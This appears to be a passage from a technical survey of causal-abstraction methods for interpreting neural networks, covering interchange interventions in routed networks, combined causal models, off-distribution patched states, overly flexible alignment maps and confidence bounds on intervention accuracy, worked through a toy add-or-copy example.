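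Liao and Li also looked for a small set of reasoning tokens responsible for the old answer. They removed tokens one at a time, measured how much each removal changed the probability of the current answer, and then masked the most influential tokens along with the answer. On 50 questions in Dream and LLaDA, masking the top 75% gave 70% accuracy with correct evidence, compared with 99% for masking all the reasoning. The reasoning's influence was spread over many positions, so patching one position at a time would probably underestimate that influence.

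## Testing an explanation when different inputs run different computations

To test an explanation, a researcher needs a prediction for each patch. These predictions come from a high-level causal model, a readable algorithm with a few variables. If the network can change its route through the computation graph, a patch may make it run a different computation from the one the algorithm was meant to describe.

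Suppose a task takes a flag and two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the answer is $x + y$ if the flag is on and $x$ if it is off. A network solves this task with two experts. An early layer writes the activation $h = (x, f)$, where $f$ is 1 when the flag is on and 0 when it is off, and a separate activation carries $y$. The router runs an adding expert when $f$ is above 0.5 and a copying expert otherwise. A researcher who knows none of this finds that $h$ matters and wants to know what it stores.

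### Three kinds of high-level model

The simplest model leaves out the route. It sets $z$ to $y$ if the flag is on and to 0 otherwise, then returns $x + z$. This gives the right answer on every input, but no variable represents the router's choice, so the model can't predict the effect of forcing a particular expert to run. Leaving out the route is most reasonable when the experts do nearly the same thing.

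A second kind of model has a variable $R$ for the route, aligned with the router's recorded choice. It returns $x + y$ when $R = 1$ and $x$ when $R = 0$. The hard part of building such a model is specifying what $R$ depends on.

One can also use a separate model for each group of inputs. Both models store $x$ in a variable $P$. The model for inputs with the flag on returns $P + y$, and the model for inputs with the flag off returns $P$. Both are simple, but if the input alone decides which one applies, neither covers a patch that sends a copying run through the adding expert.

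### Two explanations that agree when the route is frozen

Suppose the researcher includes $R$ and considers two explanations. In the value-only explanation, $h$ stores $x$, and the router reads the flag from somewhere else. In the value-and-flag explanation, $h$ stores both $x$ and the flag, and the router reads the flag from $h$. The researcher copies all of $h$ from a source run into a base run.

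| Case | Base: flag, $x$, $y$ | Source: flag, $x$ | Output, frozen route | Output, free route | Value-only prediction, free | Value-and-flag prediction, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on, 2, 3 | on, 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | off, 2, 3 | off, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | on, 2, 3 | off, 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | off, 2, 3 | on, 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | on, 4, 0 | off, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
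| 6 | off, 1, 6 | on, 7 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 13 |

When the route is frozen, both explanations predict the result of applying the base's operation to the source's $x$. This prediction is right in all six cases, so both have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. When the route is free, the value-and-flag explanation still scores 100%, but the value-only explanation is right only in cases 1, 2 and 5, so it scores 50%.

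The explanations differ only in whether $h$ influences $R$, and freezing the route removes that influence, so a researcher who used only frozen routes would have given a false explanation a perfect score. Conversely, if explanations differ only in what an expert would do with inputs it never receives, they agree under free routes but may disagree under frozen ones.

The test also misses an error in case 5. The patch switches the network from adding to copying, which the value-only explanation does not predict, but the output is the same either way because $y$ is 0. Interchange intervention accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues define it, compares only outputs. Since the software can record the route, a researcher can also score how often the explanation predicts the right expert. The value-only explanation does so in two of the six cases.

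### Interventions for testing the route

Geiger and colleagues allow one interchange intervention to take values from several inputs. A frozen-route patch is of this kind, since it takes $h$ from the source input and $R$ from the base input. To test whether $h$ influences the route, we can use the recursive interchange intervention described earlier, which replays the patched run's route without the patch:

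$$\mathcal{N}\big(b \mid R \leftarrow R(b \mid h \leftarrow h(s))\big).$$

In case 4, the patched router picks the adding expert, so the replay returns 2 + 3 = 5. The value-only explanation predicts that the patch does not affect the router and that the output stays at 2. Because the replay keeps the base run's $x$, any change in the output must come from the route.

These interventions give every changed variable a fixed value. Geiger and colleagues call them hard interventions and define two broader kinds. A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with another function. Freezing only the experts' identities is an example, because the layer still computes gate weights from the patched router logits, but only for the base run's experts. An "interventional" builds the new mechanism from the old one, for example by adding 0.5 to the logit the router computes, or by copying one direction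 of an activation and leaving the rest unchanged.

These differences affect whether an explanation can match the intervention. With hard interventions, setting a variable a second time cancels the first setting, and the order in which we set different variables doesn't matter. Soft interventions on single variables share both properties, as do copies along perpendicular directions. But adding 0.5 to a logit twice adds 1, because the second addition doesn't cancel the first. No setting of a two-valued $R$ corresponds to making the adding expert slightly more likely, so the explanation would need a graded variable for the router's preference.

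### Branches and loops in the explanation

An explanation can contain a branch even if the network has none. Geiger and colleagues describe a small dense network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three units,

$$u_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0), \quad u_2 = \max(x_2 - x_1, 0), \quad u_3 = x_1 + x_2,$$

and it outputs half their sum. They merge $u_1$ and $u_2$ into one yes-or-no variable, which gives a model that returns $x_1$ if $x_1 \geq x_2$ and $x_2$ otherwise. They present this model as an abstraction of the network, and it does give the right answer on every input, but a patch contradicts it. With (3, 1) as the base and (2, 7) as the source, the patched units are $u_1 = 0$ and $u_2 = 5$, so the network outputs (0 + 5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The branching model predicts the second base number, which is 1. The two units carry the size of the difference as well as its sign, so replacing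 them with a bare choice loses information that the output uses.

For loops, the same paper uses the example of bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order until no swap is needed. The full model has a variable for every comparison on every pass, and the variables that a short list doesn't use are set to a blank value. Removing the comparisons leaves a model of the list after each pass, and removing the passes as well leaves a model that turns an unsorted list directly into a sorted one.

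All of these could explain a looped network that sorts, but the last one would fit a network that took any number of passes, so it doesn't predict what a patch on pass 3 would do. An explanation that represents each pass can predict the patch's effect, and if it also has a variable for whether the most recent pass made a swap, it can predict when the patched run will stop.

### Combining models for different inputs

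Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed the approach with separate models for separate inputs. They divide the inputs into groups $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$ and give each group its own causal model. A variable $X$ from model $j$ has the mechanism

$$F_X^*(v) = \begin{cases} F_X^{\,j}(v) & \text{if the input is in } \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

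where $\varnothing$ marks a variable that is not in use.

One test used GPT-2 small, a dense network, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Each candidate model had one intermediate variable, such as $X$ alone or $X + Y$, and a search looked for a 256-dimensional part of the residual stream that held it. The search could locate the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum by layer 11. Between those layers, models with a partial sum such as $X + Y$ correctly predicted the results of some patches but not others, which suggested that the network was at different stages of the addition for different inputs.

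One candidate model, in which the network simply computes the whole sum, fits every patch but explains nothing about the steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure an explanation's strength as the share of inputs assigned to any other model, and its faithfulness as interchange intervention accuracy. To form the groups, they patch between all pairs of inputs in both directions. For each model, they sort the inputs by how well their patches agree with it, then add inputs to its group while accuracy stays above a chosen threshold.

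The gains were clearest in a second task, which had 64 Boolean expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". When the required accuracy was 100%, one pair of models covered 88% of the inputs at layer 10, while each model alone covered less than half. Another pair covered 75%, compared with 50% or less for either model alone. When the required accuracy was 80%, every model covered all the inputs by itself, so combining them brought no benefit. Combined models also did better than single models on addition when the required accuracy was 90% or higher.

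These results support the idea that one network can need different explanations for different inputs. They are weaker evidence for the particular groups, because the same patches determine both which inputs belong to a group and how well the group scores. More candidate explanations also give each input more chances to fit one. The method lists the inputs in each group without explaining why they belong together. In a mixture-of-experts model, a researcher could instead group inputs by the expert they use at one layer, before looking at any patching results.

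The method does not score patches between groups. With two groups of equal size, this leaves out half of all pairs, and with ten it leaves out 90%. In the add-or-copy task, grouping by flag would keep cases 1 and 2 and drop the four cases in which the route changes. Even if we scored those cases, patching an intermediate variable could not make the combined model switch, because the input alone determines which model is used. We can fix this by letting $R$ determine the model and making $R$ depend on $h$, which gives the combined model an explicit route variable.

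### Patched states that no input produces

A patch can combine values that never occur together. Suppose the natural states of two activations lie on the unit circle, and we copy the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is off the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the natural states could form, patching coordinates this way eventually produces a state outside the shape. In its experiments, three common methods, including interchange interventions with learned directions, also produced states that differed from natural ones.

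Geiger and colleagues limit the problem by defining the alignment only for values that some input produces. This definition covers the copied value but not its combination with the rest of the run. In case 4 with a frozen route, $h$ contains a flag that is on while the copying expert runs, and no input produces that combination. If one high-level variable stood for both $h$ and the route, the patched pair would have no translation into the explanation. With separate variables for $h$ and $R$, each value has a translation because each occurs in some run.

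Because selection is discrete, a small error in a patch can also change which computation runs. Suppose the researcher wants to copy only $x$ but uses a direction in $h$ that is off by 5 degrees. The base run has the flag off, $x = 1$ and $y = 6$, and the source run has the flag off and $x = 8$. The patch sets $x$ to 7.95, close to the intended 8, but it also raises $f$ from 0 to 0.61. The router switches to the adding expert, and the output is 13.95 instead of 8, although neither original run added anything. With a source value of 6, the same direction would raise $f$ only to 0.43, and the router would not switch. Small errors don't affect the router's choice until one pushes $f$ across the threshold, so the average error of a patch is a poor guide to how often it will change the computation.

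Freezing the route would bring the output back to 7.95, but it would also hide the fault in the chosen direction. A better check is to run a natural input that has the intended values, here flag off, $x = 8$ and $y = 6$, and compare its route with the patched run's. If the routes differ, the patch changed something besides $x$. This check works whenever the researcher can construct such an input.

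More general checks measure how unusual the patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, fits a normal distribution to each component's activations and computes

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

for a patched activation $a$. It flags the patch if $D$ exceeds 2, and it labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. Both rules are crude. For normally distributed activations with 768 coordinates, a typical natural value of $D$ is about 28, so the default threshold would flag almost everything. And a large effect may be just what a correct explanation predicts. It would be safer to set the threshold from the distances of natural activations that the researcher did not use to fit the distribution.

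An unusual state can be harmless, for instance if it differs only in directions that don't affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests whether detectors can tell harmless from harmful cases. Its experiments add pathways to a real model. These pathways do nothing on ordinary test prompts, so researchers can know when a patch succeeds by activating one. The paper also recounts how Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can work through a dormant pathway, and how Wu and colleagues questioned how common such cases are in practice. An expert that neither original run used is a dormant pathway, and researchers can see in the routing log when it becomes active.

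### Alignments that are too flexible

A high score is also weak evidence if the researcher could have obtained it for almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer's state differs for every input.
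- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because a state that identifies the input contains everything needed to compute the algorithm's variables. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore perform the computation attributed to the network, by computing the variables itself and, after a patch, producing a state that makes the network give the desired answer.

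In experiments, this happened even in networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the algorithm stored the order of the names. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model matched the algorithm almost perfectly before training and throughout it, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, the match improved during training along with the model's performance on the task.

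Restricting the map to linear functions is therefore an attractive reply. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) stated that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small trained networks do. But the dilemma paper cites evidence of nonlinear features in language models, and its authors say they cannot formally justify their leaning towards linear maps. *Parasite Features* shows that even a linear map can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher was looking for. In one of its tasks, the map made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

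Testing on new inputs helps if they differ enough from the training inputs. In the sentence task, the nonlinear maps passed tests on new sentences when the names had appeared in training, but accuracy was low when they had not. A researcher can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and report both scores. If the untrained network scores 95%, a score of 97% on the trained one is little evidence for the explanation.

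In a routed network, the researcher can also fix the alignment of $R$ in advance, so that $R = 1$ means that the adding expert ran. The map for $h$ must then produce the right expert as well as the right output, without redefining which expert ran. A contrived map could still meet both requirements. Fixing $R$ also specifies where that variable is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models does not do this by itself.

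### Reporting accuracy by route change

The value-only explanation scored 50% with free routes, but this average depends on the choice of cases. Separating them by whether the patch changed the route is more informative:

| | Cases | Value-only | Value-and-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route kept | 2 | 2 correct | 2 correct |
| Route switched | 4 | 1 correct | 4 correct |

Explanations with different faults can have the same average accuracy. Suppose 80% of patches keep the route. An explanation that is always right on those patches and always wrong on the others scores 80%, as does one that is right on 75% of the patches that keep the route and all of those that switch it. At a layer where half the patches switch the route, the first would score 50% and the second 87.5%. A researcher who compared only the averages might conclude that the first explanation is less accurate at this layer than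 at the other, when only the mix of patches has changed. Reporting the accuracy for each group, along with its size, prevents this mistake and also avoids the bias, described earlier, from keeping only the pairs whose route stays the same.

Average effects can mislead more severely, because effects with opposite signs can cancel. For example, suppose two runs both have $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, with the flag on in the first and off in the second. Patching $h$ from the second run into the first lowers the output from 5 to 2, and the reverse patch raises it from 2 to 5. The average effect is 0, although $h$ determines the operation in both runs. The average absolute effect is 3.

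How many patches this requires depends on the precision wanted. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats accuracy as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. If a researcher fixes the number of patches $n$ in advance and draws them independently, the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 patches. To have both groups within 5 points at once, we can halve $\delta$ for each, which takes 877 patches per group. If only 10% of patches switch the route, that means running about 8,770. Using the same few inputs in many pairs breaks the assumption of independence, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

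The formula also fails if the researcher watches the results and stops when they look good. For that case, Asiaee uses intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version widens the margin at 738 patches from 5 points to about 11. A tighter version tests each candidate average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit and bets on each result at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. The 95% interval excludes the candidate if the gambler's capital ever reaches 20 units. When the scores vary little, the tighter version needs far fewer runs. For one compressed image classifier, it established agreement of at least 90% with the original network in 64 runs, compared with 1,141 for the simple version.

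The compressed network's estimated agreement was 99% when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped between runs, but it agreed only 69% of the time when that chance was 50%. An accuracy figure therefore needs to be reported with the distribution of patches used to measure it, including how often the patches change the route in a routed network.

Asiaee recommends comparing two explanations on the same patches. The value-only and value-and-flag explanations make identical predictions whenever the route stays the same, so only patches that switch the route can distinguish them. A researcher may therefore want to oversample these patches and weight the results to recover the original average. Suppose 10% of patches switch the route, and the researcher draws half the sample normally and half from patches predicted to switch it. If those predictions are correct, 55% of the sample switches.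 Each switching patch gets a weight of 0.10/0.55 ≈ 0.18, and each of the others gets 0.90/0.45 = 2. In Asiaee's tests, a similar scheme helped find failures but roughly doubled the number of runs needed to confirm that an accurate model was accurate.

Clipping each run's score before averaging can hide opposite effects. For patches meant to restore a behavior, Asiaee's score is the fraction restored, with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If a patch fully restores the behavior in half the runs and does equal damage in the other half, the unclipped average is 0 but the clipped average is 0.5. Route switches can produce this pattern, so the clipped score should appear with the share of runs in which the patch did damage.

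These intervals measure only sampling error. An untrained network could have a nearly perfect score with a very narrow interval if the alignment map is flexible enough.
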